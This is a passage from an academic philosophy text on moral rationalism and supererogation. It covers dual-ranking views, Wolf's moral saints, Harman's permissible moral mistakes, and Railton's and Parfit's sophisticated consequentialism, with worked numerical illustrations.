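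The objection still has some force when people reconsider halfway. If the burns they have yet to suffer are severe enough, turning back may be permissible at that point, although planning from the start to turn back would have been impermissible.

### Dual ranking and the decisive moral reason view

Portmore's own dual-ranking theory ranks acts once by moral reasons and once by all reasons. An act is morally permissible if no alternative has both more moral reason and more reason overall in its favour. (His official version counts only moral reasons that have some requiring weight.) Going into the burning building is permissible, because no alternative has more moral reason in its favour. Standing by is also permissible, unless there is more reason overall to go in.

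De Kenessey thinks this gives nonmoral reasons too large a role. On his decisive moral reason view, an act is morally required only if the moral reasons for it *on their own* outweigh all the reasons, moral and nonmoral, for any alternative.

Suppose that weights add up, and write *M*(*a*) and *N*(*a*) for the weights of the moral and nonmoral reasons for *a*. The two views then say that *a* is required when the following holds for every alternative *b*:

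- Dual ranking: *M*(*a*) > *M*(*b*), and *M*(*a*) + *N*(*a*) > *M*(*b*) + *N*(*b*).
- Decisive moral reason: *M*(*a*) > *M*(*b*) + *N*(*b*).

Both imply moral rationalism, and they usually agree. They disagree about cases like this:

| Act | Moral reasons | Nonmoral reasons | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Under dual ranking, A is required because there is more moral reason to do A than B (60 against 0) and more reason overall (100 against 80). On de Kenessey's view, A is optional because the moral reasons for A (60) do not outweigh the reasons for B (80). A is the best act overall only when its nonmoral reasons are also counted.

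In the full version of Joan's choice between Dallas and New York, Joan has always dreamed of a career in publishing, and this matters more to her well-being than the attractions of Dallas. So overall she ought to take the publishing job in New York. The only moral difference between the jobs is still the cleaner beach. Dual ranking implies that she would be acting *wrongly* if she went to Dallas. De Kenessey finds this incredible, since the litter is far too trivial to create a duty to take a particular job.

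Thomas Schmidt, who also defends a version of dual ranking, reaches the opposite verdict about similar cases. He thinks permissibility depends on how much the agent loses overall, in nonmoral terms, by doing the morally better thing. Joan loses nothing overall by choosing New York, and the beach gets cleaned if she does, so it is fair to ask why she should be allowed to choose otherwise.

Schmidt's argument is convincing in some cases. Suppose two buttons would each give you $1,000,000, and one would also send $100 to Oxfam. You must obviously press that one. De Kenessey can agree, even though $100 for Oxfam does not outweigh a million dollars for you. He argues that the million is no reason to press one button *rather than* the other, since you get it either way. But New York offers Joan something different from what Dallas offers, and it matters more, so her reasons to choose Dallas are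 outweighed but do not disappear.

The same point applies to the table. If 40 units of the nonmoral reasons for B consist of the same benefit that A provides, those units cancel out. B then has 40 units left against A's 60, so A is required on both views. A defender of dual ranking could argue that if all nonmoral reasons came down to a single good, such as the agent's pleasure, perhaps everything would cancel in this way and the two views would never disagree. De Kenessey needs at least some personal goods to differ in kind.

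His main argument relies on a claim about blame, not on intuitions about jobs. He thinks that people who do wrong without an excuse must have given moral reasons too little weight, and that this is what we blame them for. Suppose Joan gives the litter the weight it deserves, and chooses Dallas only because she underestimates how much a publishing career would mean to her. If her choice is wrong, nobody could sensibly blame her for it.

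A supporter of dual ranking might reply that Joan has an excuse, because Portmore's argument from blame concerns people who *knowingly* do wrong, and Joan does not know how strong her reasons to choose New York are. This reply fails if we suppose that she fully understands all her reasons and goes to Dallas out of homesickness and weakness of will. She would be foolish about her own life, but it would still be odd to blame her because of the beach.

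De Kenessey also borrows a real example from Archer. A man known as Free Help Guy offered free help to anyone who contacted him, and said he got more out of it than anyone else. If helping was both morally best and best overall, dual ranking implies he was obliged to do it. Most people would say he went beyond his duty, even though he benefited.

### Dorsey's extortion argument

Dorsey thinks that any view on which self-interest can morally justify doing less than the best will justify far too much. He asks us to compare two people. Gus has inherited some money and wants a new car, which would let him see much more of his partner, who lives in a distant town. He could instead donate the money to Oxfam and save ten lives. Stan wants a car for the same reasons, but it is Jerry who has inherited the money. Stan can get it by beating Jerry up, and he would escape punishment. Dorsey argues roughly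 as follows:

1. It is morally permissible for Gus to buy the car, although donating would be better.
2. It is morally permissible to beat Jerry up if this is the way to save ten lives.
3. So the moral reason not to beat Jerry up is no stronger than the moral reason to save ten lives.
4. If wanting the car can justify Gus in not acting on a moral reason, it can justify Stan in not acting on one that is no stronger.
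5. So it is morally permissible for Stan to beat Jerry up and take his money.

The conclusion is absurd. Saying that ten lives are too few to justify the beating doesn't help. Many people would still think Gus could keep his money even if giving it up would save a hundred people, and Dorsey thinks beating someone up to save that many is plainly permissible.

Portmore could reply that step 3 overlooks the difference between justifying and requiring weight. Step 2 shows that the reason to save ten people has enough *justifying* weight to make the beating permissible. Gus's case, by contrast, depends on how much *requiring* weight that reason has. Some invented numbers show that these can come apart:

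| Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| To save ten lives | 300 | 100 |
| Not to beat Jerry up | 200 | 200 |
| To get the car | 150 | 0 |

Beating Jerry up to save ten lives is permissible because the reasons for it weigh 300 and the reasons against it weigh 200. Gus may buy his car because the reasons for buying it outweigh the reasons against, 150 to 100. Stan may not beat Jerry up to get a car, because the reasons for doing so weigh 150 and the reasons against weigh 200.

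This blocks the argument, but Portmore would still have to explain why the reason to save lives should have more justifying than requiring weight. One piece of evidence is that harming someone moderately to save several others often seems permissible but not obligatory, and still does if one more person could be saved. Separate justifying and requiring weights would explain this, but parity might too.

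Another possible reply is that Stan's interest in the car does not count at all, because he could satisfy it only by hurting Jerry. Context can affect reasons in this way. A person's enjoyment normally gives others a reason to help them, but perhaps not if they enjoy humiliating people. Dorsey answers that the harm to Jerry already counts as a reason against the beating, so it would be arbitrary to let it cancel Stan's interest as well.

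Dorsey prefers to redefine a supererogatory act as one that is especially good morally but not required *overall*, when all of a person's reasons count. He imagines Rose, a retiree who gives up many things she enjoys to support a struggling local family. Even if morality requires Rose to do this, Dorsey thinks it natural to say that she goes beyond the call of duty, provided that she is not required to do it overall. He can then keep the simple principle that people are morally required to do whatever they have most moral reason to do.

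Archer objects that this leaves no need for the category of supererogation. Philosophers introduced it because it seems inappropriate to demand acts like the soldier's or to blame people for omitting them. Dorsey denies that moral duties are connected with demands and blame in this way, so he has no reason to posit acts that go beyond duty. If he only wants to capture the ordinary phrase "beyond the call of duty", he is using the wrong sense of "duty". "You must take your medicine" can express what someone has to do overall, but "You have a duty to take your medicine" sounds like a moral claim.

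These are good objections to Dorsey's definition, but they do not answer the argument about Gus and Stan. To answer it, Portmore needs something like the reply based on two kinds of weight.

### Going too far beyond the call of duty

Tucker describes a soldier, Bernie, who could jump on a grenade and die to spare a comrade a mild burn. Almost everyone would agree that Bernie ought overall to stay safe. Philosophers who share Portmore's view of supererogation usually add that jumping would be morally permissible, because only Bernie's own interests count against it. Tucker argues that Portmore's way of defending moral rationalism prevents him from saying this.

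Tucker constructs a parallel to Portmore's argument from blame, but about permissible acts:

1. If an act is morally permissible, a person is morally blameless for freely and knowingly doing it.
2. A person is morally blameless for freely and knowingly doing something only if it is permissible overall.
3. So whatever is morally permissible is also permissible overall.

Jumping is not permissible overall for Bernie, so it is not morally permissible either. Something must therefore morally require him to stay safe, and the obvious candidate is his interest in staying alive. Self-interest would then have moral requiring weight, which by Portmore's own standards would make it a moral reason.

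The requiring weight need not be large. Tucker supposes that a soldier's life has a justifying weight of 1,000 and a requiring weight of 10, while preventing a mild burn has a weight of 1 of each kind. Jumping is then impermissible for Bernie, because the justifying weight of preventing the burn is less than the requiring weight of his life. If saving five lives has a weight of 500 of each kind, Liv may either jump or stay safe, because 500 is more than the requiring weight of her life but less than its justifying weight.

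One might try to explain Bernie's duty without appealing to self-interest. Perhaps he owes it to himself to preserve his autonomy, develop his talents or keep promises to himself. Tucker responds with a case in which jumping would paralyse Bernie from the waist down but leave him free to develop a rare talent for composing music, and in which he has made himself no relevant promises. Jumping to prevent a mild burn would still be foolish. Bernie also has less reason to stay safe when jumping would harm him less, which suggests that the duty depends on his interests.

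The weak point is step 2 of the parallel argument. Someone who knowingly orders Pepsi when they would enjoy Coke more may be making a small mistake overall, but they have no reason to feel guilty. Tucker concedes that the step is not very plausible, but he insists that Portmore's corresponding premise, that people are blameworthy only for acts they lack sufficient reason to do, is no better supported.

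Portmore defends that premise by saying that people can be blamed only because they can respond to reasons, including nonmoral ones. Tucker imagines creatures who can respond to moral reasons but not to reasons of self-interest. If one of them murdered a rich neighbour to benefit a poorer one, it could surely be blameworthy. The example weakens Portmore's defence, but it does not make the two premises equally plausible, because one can think that moral blame always requires a mistake about one's reasons without thinking that every such mistake deserves moral blame.

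Tucker rejects both forms of rationalism. He notes that Darwall could accept both, because Darwall thinks people are accountable to themselves as well as to others, so Bernie could wrong himself by jumping. If Bernie's interests have requiring weight, Muñoz's rule implies that staying safe is also morally *better* than jumping, since 10 is more than 1. Someone who maximised moral value would then stay safe. On Portmore's view, jumping is still the morally best act, so someone who maximised moral value would die to prevent a mild burn.

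## Whether the morally best act is the best act overall

A soldier who dies to spare a comrade a mild burn may be doing something morally admirable, but he is hardly doing what he has most reason to do. Such choices are rare, and most of the argument about whether the morally best act is the best overall concerns the many people who could give away far more of their time and money than they do.

### Wolf's moral saints

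In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and she describes two kinds. The Loving Saint finds happiness in other people's happiness and gives gladly, while the Rational Saint wants what most people want but gives it up out of duty and feels the loss. Wolf thinks it would not be particularly rational or good for a person to aim to be either.

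One of her reasons is lack of time. Someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam is not reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving their backhand. Nobody needs any one of these pursuits to live well, but a life without any such pursuit seems barren. Other interests conflict with sainthood even if they take very little time. A sarcastic wit involves a certain resignation about people's faults, whereas a saint ought to look for the best in everyone. Gourmet cooking uses resources that could do more good elsewhere, so people can defend it only if they need not justify everything they do against the most beneficial alternative.

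Saints might have such interests by luck. For instance, a good golf game could help secure a large donation. But a saint could not encourage an interest in golf for its own sake, and would have to give the game up once it stopped being useful.

One could object that any single-minded life has the same fault. An Olympic swimmer also misses a great deal, and it is not obvious that being well-rounded is better than being an Olympic swimmer or a saint. Wolf replies that the swimmer has one very strong desire and decides it is worth sacrificing others for, whereas for the saint, morality is a standard that every other desire has to meet. If the Loving Saint can give up a fishing trip without a pang, she doubts that he ever loved fishing. If the Rational Saint loves fishing but never goes, she suspects self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

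These suspicions seem unfair, since someone who readily cancels a fishing trip to drive a neighbour to hospital may still love fishing. Wolf also concedes that we may dislike saints because they make us aware of our own faults. Her better argument is that saints lack some good qualities that people are right to admire and cultivate. Groucho Marx's comedy is an achievement, and if it is good for people to strive for such achievements, they have nonmoral reasons to do so.

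These reasons go beyond self-interest. The Loving Saint is happy, because what he wants for himself is what morality requires, yet Wolf thinks some of us would have reason to be sorry if our children became like him. She attributes such judgements to a "point of view of individual perfection", which concerns what kind of person it would be good to be. This need not be the kind of person who gets the most out of life.

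Wolf accepts that saints are morally better than other people. She thinks Mother Teresa was morally better than Jane Austen, but that it is just as rational and good to take Austen as a role model. She therefore rejects the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. But if the two lives are equally good, someone who chooses Mother Teresa's makes no mistake. To show that the morally best life is not always the best overall, one needs a case in which a morally worse life is better overall. Wolf allows that there may be such cases, but most of her argument supports the weaker claim that a morally worse life can be equally good.

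### Adams on real saints

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are nothing like the ones Wolf describes. St Francis was eccentric rather than bland, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice. Many saints have had an exceptional capacity for joy. Adams thinks Wolf wrongly assumes that morally perfect people must maximise moral value in every action. We do not usually think a half-hour nap reveals a moral imperfection, even if the person could have spent the time examining their conscience.

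Albert Schweitzer, whom many people have regarded as a saint, kept a piano while doing humanitarian work in Africa. He played it even before he realised that keeping up his skill would help him raise money. He could very likely have spent the time on something morally worthier, but this does not make him any less of a saint.

Adams explains this freedom in religious terms. Wolf's saint never has a moment to spare because there are more needs than could ever be met. Actual saints trust in a divine goodness that more than meets every need, so they have time for things that do not have to be done. God may also care about beauty, in which case Bach could have been a saint. People without this faith may find it harder to justify spending time at the piano.

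Adams defends saints, but not the view that the morally best act is always the best overall. If Schweitzer was right to play the piano when he could have been doing something morally worthier, the best act overall can differ from the morally best one. Adams agrees with Wolf that morality, understood as concern for other people's good, is too narrow to deserve anyone's maximal devotion.

### The banker and the aspirin

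The Wall Street banker who gives away most of a large salary is a modern version of Wolf's saint. Portmore explains why some effective altruists recommend this life over nursing or teaching. A nurse improves the world only by being better at the job than whoever would otherwise have had it. But someone else in the banker's job would almost certainly have spent the money on luxuries, so the banker's donations make a much bigger difference. Some effective altruists also put the risk of dying from donating a kidney at one in 4,000, and infer that people who refuse to donate value their own lives 4,000 times as much as a stranger's.

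The inference about kidneys is hasty, since someone might refuse to donate one because of the operation and recovery, not just the risk of death. A person can also be an effective altruist without living like the banker, by treating doing good as one project among several. But these arguments show how much more good a person might do by giving up ordinary comforts.

Portmore cites work by the philosopher Amy Berg in support of a more rounded life. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Notre Dame's *Philosophy Talk* (2020), Berg argues that many of us should aspire to well-roundedness, which has benefits both in itself and as a means to other things, although it risks making us dilettantes. But the banker could have good reasons to live differently without having *more* reason to do so, since the banker's donations might save many lives. Portmore says only that the banker's life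 "may not be" the best overall.

Portmore is more definite about giving away one's last aspirin, where much less is at stake. The nonmoral reason to keep it clearly outweighs the moral reason to give it away, since one's own migraine is much worse than the other person's mild headache.

It is less clear that giving the aspirin away is morally best. A utilitarian would say this is morally worse than keeping it, because it leaves more pain in the world. The example shows a conflict only if one's own pain does not count morally the way a stranger's does. Portmore accepts this, though he allows that people may have a moral duty to make sure they themselves flourish. If they do, it would be wrong to die to save someone from a mild burn. But a migraine does not usually prevent anyone from flourishing, so this duty would not require the person to keep the aspirin.

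In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Harman (2016) gives an example that does not depend on ignoring the agent's interests. Brenda has spent years preparing for her dream job and has just applied for it. She then learns that an acquaintance, Rose, is applying too. Rose has worked equally hard, is in a somewhat worse job, and supports a family that would benefit from the higher salary, so she would gain more from the job than Brenda would. Brenda expects herself and Rose to be the strongest candidates, but cannot predict which would succeed. Harman thinks that withdrawing would be morally better, but that overall Brenda ought not to withdraw.

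Utilitarians cannot avoid a conflict here by counting Brenda's interests, since Rose's are greater, so they would have to say that Brenda ought to withdraw. Harman claims only that each of her stories could be true, not that the facts in them prove her verdicts. But if even one such story could be true, the morally best act need not be the best overall.

### Whether a rounded life has moral value

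A defender of the moral ideal might say that the good things in a rounded life are themselves morally valuable. They could be useful as a means, since a banker who never rests may end up giving less. Wolf accepts that some leisure can make people more useful, but thinks a committed utilitarian would have to ration it severely and be ready to give up any hobby that stopped serving the general interest. But someone who grows roses because they are beautiful would not give them up for a hobby that produced slightly more happiness.

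Another possibility is that developing oneself has moral value in its own right. Adams points out that some people have thought our own perfection should sometimes take precedence over other people's welfare. Portmore agrees that some talents matter morally, and thinks it would have been wrong for Mozart to waste his musical gifts even if he would have been just as well off as a mason. But nobody has a duty to learn to walk long distances on their hands, even if they would love to get into the record books. So a banker with a great musical gift may have a moral reason to take lessons, while one who would merely enjoy them has a nonmoral reason.

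A more radical proposal is to expand morality to include creativity, personal bearing and a sense of style. Wolf objects that no small set of ideals could cover all the good ways to live, and that it seems wrong to blame people who lack good taste. She also thinks we hope people will do some valuable things for nonmoral reasons, as when a father helps his son. However, a father can help his son out of love even if helping him is also morally valuable. And on Portmore's definition, a moral reason can favour an act even if no one would be to blame for omitting it.

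So one could count at least some of these goods as moral, as philosophers who think all reasons are moral already do. But this does not show that a rounded life is morally best, because the goods must also have enough moral weight to outweigh the good one could do for others. Wolf says that the happiness a richer life would bring to oneself and one's neighbours is "pathetically small" compared with what one could do for the sick and starving. If everyone's happiness counts equally in morality, the banker's life could still be morally best. A rounded life would be morally better only if personal goods had much more moral weight than equal counting gives them.

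### Whether moral reasons outweigh the rest

Others would accept that the banker has nonmoral reasons to live differently but say that moral reasons defeat them. They might hold that moral reasons always defeat nonmoral ones, though it is hard to believe that the litter does so in Joan's choice between two jobs. Portmore discusses Darwall's suggestion that moral reasons sometimes "silence" other reasons instead of merely outweighing them. For example, a torturer's pleasure in seeing a victim squirm seems to count for nothing. Portmore is not convinced that this pleasure was ever a reason for torture. In any case, the pleasure of going to the theatre does not involve enjoying anybody's suffering, so it is much harder to see why it should count for nothing.

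It is more plausible that moral reasons usually prevail when lives are at stake. They would not need special priority to do so, since they could just be much weightier than a preference for nights at the theatre. But then whether the morally best act is best overall depends on how much good the person would do. Adams doubts that everyone who devotes themselves to humanitarian work would accomplish as much as Wolf assumes, so the morally best life might be best overall for some people but not for others.

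### Harman's moral mistakes

Harman argues that even after people have done their duty, moral reasons sometimes outweigh their reasons to do what suits them best, though Brenda's case might suggest otherwise. In her version of Portmore's case of the student's extra draft, a tired professor called Amanda receives a third draft from her student Joe at 11 p.m. Commenting on it would take half an hour and might save his scholarship. Amanda knows she has no obligation to comment but concludes that she should, and Harman agrees.

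If Amanda went to bed instead, she would be making what Harman calls a morally permissible moral mistake. A person makes a moral mistake when she does something that, because of moral reasons, she ought overall not to do. Harman uses "moral reasons" to mean reasons that concern other people, and all the reasons for reading the draft concern Joe. Amanda could be criticised for not responding properly to these reasons, but she would not be blameworthy, and it would be inappropriate for Joe to resent her.

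Someone could object that when an act goes beyond duty, it is never true that one ought overall to do it or not to do it. But Harman thinks that going beyond duty is sometimes plainly a mistake. In one example, Betsy feels a mild headache coming on, and about a third of her headaches turn into severe migraines unless she lies down at once. A six-year-old neighbour comes to the door and asks to perform a song for her. He would understand if she said no, and she ought to lie down. An objector who accepts this has to say that beyond the call of duty, nonmoral reasons can settle what one ought to do but moral reasons never can. Harman finds this asymmetry odd, and it is hard to think of a good reason for it.

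The moral reasons need not be reasons to do good. Cara has promised to collect Sam, a nervous flier, from the airport, but her car breaks down. The mechanic can repair it in two days for $100 or in two hours for $200. Harman thinks the unexpected expense releases Cara from her obligation, but that she may still be right to pay for the faster repair because she promised.

The overall ought can side with morality without favouring the morally best act. Ellen, another professor with a small child, receives two drafts at 11 p.m. Jeff is in the same position as Joe, and helping him would take half an hour. George is struggling too, and if he has to drop out he will also be deported, but helping him would take all night. Harman says that helping George would be morally best, but that Ellen ought overall to help Jeff and then get some sleep. Some invented numbers fit her verdict:

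| What Ellen does | Moral value | Nonmoral value | Overall value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goes straight to bed | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Helps Jeff | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Helps George | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Staying up all night for George would maximise moral value, and going straight to bed would violate no duty, but neither is the best option overall.

### When the two must coincide

Write *M*(*a*) for the moral value of an act *a* and *N*(*a*) for its nonmoral value. There are four situations in which the morally best act must also be the best overall:

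- All reasons are moral, and each has the same weight morally as it has overall.
- Moral value has absolute priority, so that any moral advantage beats any nonmoral one, and a single act has more moral value than all the others.
- The available acts do not differ in nonmoral value.
- The same act is best both morally and nonmorally.

If moral value has absolute priority, it matters whether only one act is morally best, because nonmoral value can break ties. If Gyges can gain a throne honestly, remaining a shepherd may be just as good morally but is worse overall. Ties also matter in the fourth situation, because someone who looked only at moral value could choose an act that was tied for morally best but was nonmorally worse.

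The two acts can also coincide when none of these conditions holds. Suppose, for illustration, that overall value is the sum *V*(*a*) = *M*(*a*) + *N*(*a*), leaving aside whether such sums make sense. A morally best act *b* is then best overall exactly when, for every alternative *a*,

*M*(*b*) − *M*(*a*) ≥ *N*(*a*) − *N*(*b*).

For the morally best act to be best overall, its moral advantage over each alternative must be at least as large as any nonmoral disadvantage. Helping George fails this test because it is morally better than helping Jeff by 2 units but nonmorally worse by 7.

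### How much a moral maximiser can lose

On the same assumption, it is possible to put a limit on how much overall value someone loses by maximising moral value alone. Let *b* be the act with the highest moral value, and let *a* be the best act overall. The loss is

*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) = [*M*(*a*) − *M*(*b*)] + [*N*(*a*) − *N*(*b*)].

The first bracket cannot be positive, because no act has more moral value than *b*. So

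*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) ≤ *N*(*a*) − *N*(*b*).

The loss is therefore at most the difference in nonmoral value between the best act overall and the act chosen. If Ellen helps George, her act has 7 fewer units of nonmoral value than the best act overall but 2 more units of moral value, so the loss is 5 units of overall value.

An invented example shows how the loss depends on the moral stakes. Someone has ten free hours and gives *x* of them to aid work. Each hour of aid produces *m* units of moral value, so *M* = *mx*. The remaining hours have a nonmoral value of *N* = 20√(10 − *x*). The first hour of leisure therefore matters most, adding 20 units, while the second adds about 8.

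Someone who maximises *M* gives all ten hours, which has an overall value of 10*m*. To find the best choice overall, one looks for the point at which a little more aid adds exactly as much moral value as it takes away in nonmoral value. This happens when

*m* = 10/√(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 10 − 100/*m*².

(If *m* is below about 3.2, this formula gives a negative number, and it is best to keep all ten hours.) The overall value of the best choice is

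*m*(10 − 100/*m*²) + 200/*m* = 10*m* + 100/*m*.

So someone who gives all ten hours loses 100/*m*. Three values of *m* give these results:

| Moral value of an hour of aid (*m*) | Best number of hours to give | Overall value of the best choice | Overall value of giving all ten hours | Loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 7.2 | 76.7 | 60 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 9.75 | 205 | 200 | 5 |
| 60 | 9.97 | 601.7 | 600 | 1.7 |

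When *m* is 6, giving all ten hours loses more than a fifth of the value the person could have achieved. When *m* is 60, the best choice is to keep just 100 seconds, and giving everything loses less than 0.3 per cent of the achievable value. Keeping all ten hours would be far worse, losing about 538.

If the banker's situation is like the last row, the morally best act is not quite the best overall, but the difference hardly matters. Wolf's remark about the "pathetically small" gains of a richer life does not establish this, because she was comparing amounts of happiness. We can know how much happiness an hour of aid produces without knowing *m*, which depends on how much other people's happiness should weigh against one's own projects in deciding what to do overall. Someone who agrees with Harman about Brenda thinks one's own projects can count for more than an impartial comparison suggests,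 which would make *m* smaller.

Having a great deal of good at stake also does not by itself make the loss small. Suppose a doctor can choose between two postings. One has a moral value of 1,000 and a nonmoral value of 0, because it would separate her from her children. The other has a moral value of 999 and a nonmoral value of 50. Choosing the first loses 49 units overall, although both postings do enormous good. The loss in the last row is small because each hour taken from aid would sacrifice a lot of moral value, whereas choosing the second posting sacrifices only 1 unit.

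The limit on the loss also depends on overall value being the sum of the two values. Suppose a life combining aid with other interests is worth more than the sum of its parts, so that anyone who keeps at least one hour gets a bonus of 80 units. With *m* at 60, the best choice is now to give nine hours, which is worth 540 + 20 + 80 = 640. Giving all ten is still worth 600, so the loss is 40, although the difference in nonmoral value is only 20.

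## Aiming at moral value and achieving it

The doctor who takes the posting with slightly more moral value does worse overall, but she achieves the moral value she aimed at. Not everyone who aims at moral value achieves it. Someone who constantly thinks about it may produce less of it than someone who seldom does.

### Standards and decision procedures

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning stops him from playing his best. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and worry less about his performance. He takes the advice, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better. He still wants to win, and would have given up the new approach if it had not worked, but he no longer tells himself that only winning matters.

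Winning is the player's standard of success, and concentrating on the game is his way of meeting it. In ethics, a standard determines which acts are best, while a decision procedure is a way of choosing what to do. Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best outcome. They can accept this as a standard without thinking that people should compare outcomes every time they choose. Railton calls the standard "objective consequentialism". He calls the view that people should always try to work out which act is best, and then do it, "subjective consequentialism".

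In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives an example of comparing uncertain outcomes, in which someone must choose whether to go west or east to save lives. Going west gives a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20, while going east will certainly save 30. The expected number of lives saved by going west is 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 40, so the person ought to go west, given what they know. But going west will probably save fewer people than going east, so even a good procedure can lead to an act that falls short of the standard.

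Often it is better not to calculate. Railton mentions emergencies, which leave no time for it, and choices such as which shoelace to tie first, which do not matter enough. Someone who always had to calculate how long to deliberate would also have to calculate how long to spend on *that* calculation, and so on without end. Calculation can also stop people from acting, as when a timid employee deliberates about whether to ask for a rise and loses his nerve. People who care about outcomes therefore have reason to develop habits that bypass deliberation. A habit of rushing to help will sometimes lead to a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented, but it is still worth having if hesitation would usually do more harm.

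### Pure do-gooders

Parfit calls a moral theory indirectly collectively self-defeating if people would achieve its aims less well when several of them tried to. He thinks this is probably true of consequentialism. If everyone were a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to make outcomes as good as possible, the world might be worse than if people had certain other motives.

Part of the explanation is that most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people or wanting to do one's work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on such desires. This would make the world less happy even if they all always chose the best act, because the loss would come from their dispositions rather than their choices. Pure do-gooders might also choose badly. Someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that killing that person would be for the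 best. Parfit concludes that it is better for people to have a strong aversion to killing, which gives way only when they believe that doing so would make the outcome very much better.

Parfit assumes these facts about human psychology without trying to prove them. They also concern what would happen if *everyone* were a pure do-gooder. Since most people will go on loving their families and friends, he accepts that it may be best for a few people to avoid close ties and become pure do-gooders. So his argument does not show that Portmore's Wall Street banker has the wrong motives.

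Even if consequentialism is self-defeating in this way, it may be true. Parfit denies that the theory fails in its own terms, because it implies that people should try to acquire other motives if those would lead to better outcomes. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. But this would be right because of its consequences, as objective consequentialism implies.

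Some philosophers object that people must always be able to recognise and teach the true moral theory without violating it. Railton replies that this begs the question, since consequentialists also judge adopting and teaching a theory by the consequences.

Parfit describes a mother, Clare, who can either benefit her child or give a stranger a much greater benefit. She loves her child, so she benefits the child. As a consequentialist, she believes she is acting wrongly, because she thinks the outcome is worse even if a parent's care is valuable in itself. But she also believes it would be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, because this love belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have. Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing".

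One could object that Clare acted voluntarily and could have helped the stranger. She can reply that she would have helped only if her motives had been different, and that the outcome would then have been worse on the whole. If this makes her motives sound too much like fate, she can say instead that her love makes it very hard to help the stranger, so she is morally bad "only in a very weak sense".

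Her defence depends on how much is at stake. If she had to choose between saving her child and saving several strangers, her love might do more harm than good, and she could not then defend it as being for the best.

Clare's case also bears on moral rationalism. Portmore's argument for it assumes that anyone who freely and knowingly does wrong without an excuse is blameworthy. Clare seems to act freely and knowingly, so Portmore must say that she has an excuse, that she is to blame after all, or that benefiting her child was not wrong. Most people would probably choose the third option, but a consequentialist can't.

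### Juan and Linda

Railton contrasts two husbands. John takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. He explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. He is fond of her too, so it is no great burden. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation, since she might have hoped he cared for her at least partly for her sake.

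Juan is just as attentive to his wife, Linda, but he says he does things for her because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better if people can have close relationships, and that nobody could have one while constantly asking who needed help most. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out.

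Railton suggests that Juan may be what he calls a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Juan usually acts out of love, without thinking about the general good. But he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan decides to make an extra trip to see her. He could instead stay home and send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which would do more good even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. According to objective consequentialism, Juan acts wrongly by making the trip. But he may still have the character he ought to have, since a less devoted Juan might become cynical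 and self-centred and do less good in the end.

Both judgements can be true. For example, suppose Juan faces this choice 20 times, and each trip does 1 unit of good while each donation would do 3.

| Juan's character | Good from the 20 choices | Good from the rest of his life | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Devoted, and always makes the trip | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Detached, and always sends the money | 60 | 120 | 180 |

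Each trip falls short of the best available act by 2 units. But if Juan became detached enough to send the money, he would gain 40 units from these choices and lose 80 elsewhere. His total would be highest, at 260, if he were devoted in the rest of his life and sent the money every time. Railton's point is that Juan may have no available character that would produce that combination.

Whether real people are like this is an empirical question. Someone might be able to make an exception for the well without becoming colder, and that person could not defend the trip this way.

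Another worry is that Juan is not truly committed to Linda if he would change his life for moral reasons. Railton answers that a commitment can be real without overriding all others. Otherwise no one could be committed to both a spouse and a child, because those commitments can conflict and at most one could prevail.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought that moral reflection can be out of place even when it reaches the right answer. His example is a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. As Callcut describes it, Charles Fried had tried to explain why the man may save her by suggesting that her being his wife is a matter of chance, so saving her is no more unfair than drawing lots. The other person's spouse could just as easily have been the rescuer. Williams replied that if the man needs a moral principle to tell him that he may prefer his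 wife, he has "one thought too many".

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, makes a similar complaint. A patient is in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when a visitor comes across town to cheer him up. The patient thanks him for being such a good friend. The visitor protests that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks will be best. It gradually becomes clear that he means this literally and is not just being modest. He may have come because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

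On one account, the visitor goes wrong because he fails at his own aim. He wanted to cheer the patient up, but his explanation will have had the opposite effect. Stocker argues along these lines, claiming that the more directly people live by modern moral theories, the less they achieve goods such as love and friendship. This complaint is about the visitor's procedure, and Railton's approach deals with it fairly well, because a sophisticated consequentialist would try to become a real friend.

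But suppose the visitor had kept his motives to himself. The patient would have been just as cheerful, yet something would still have been missing. Stocker's explanation is that a theory on which love is valuable may still give no value to the person one loves. If only the amount of love or some other good matters, anyone who provided as much would do just as well.

A consequentialist can accept part of this complaint by counting friendship as good in itself, as Railton does. A visit from a secret do-gooder is then less valuable than one from a friend, even if the patient never knows the difference. But a friend seems to come because this particular person is ill, not to add to the amount of friendship in the world. If the friend could create slightly more friendship by introducing two lonely strangers, the patient would still have a special claim on the friend's time.

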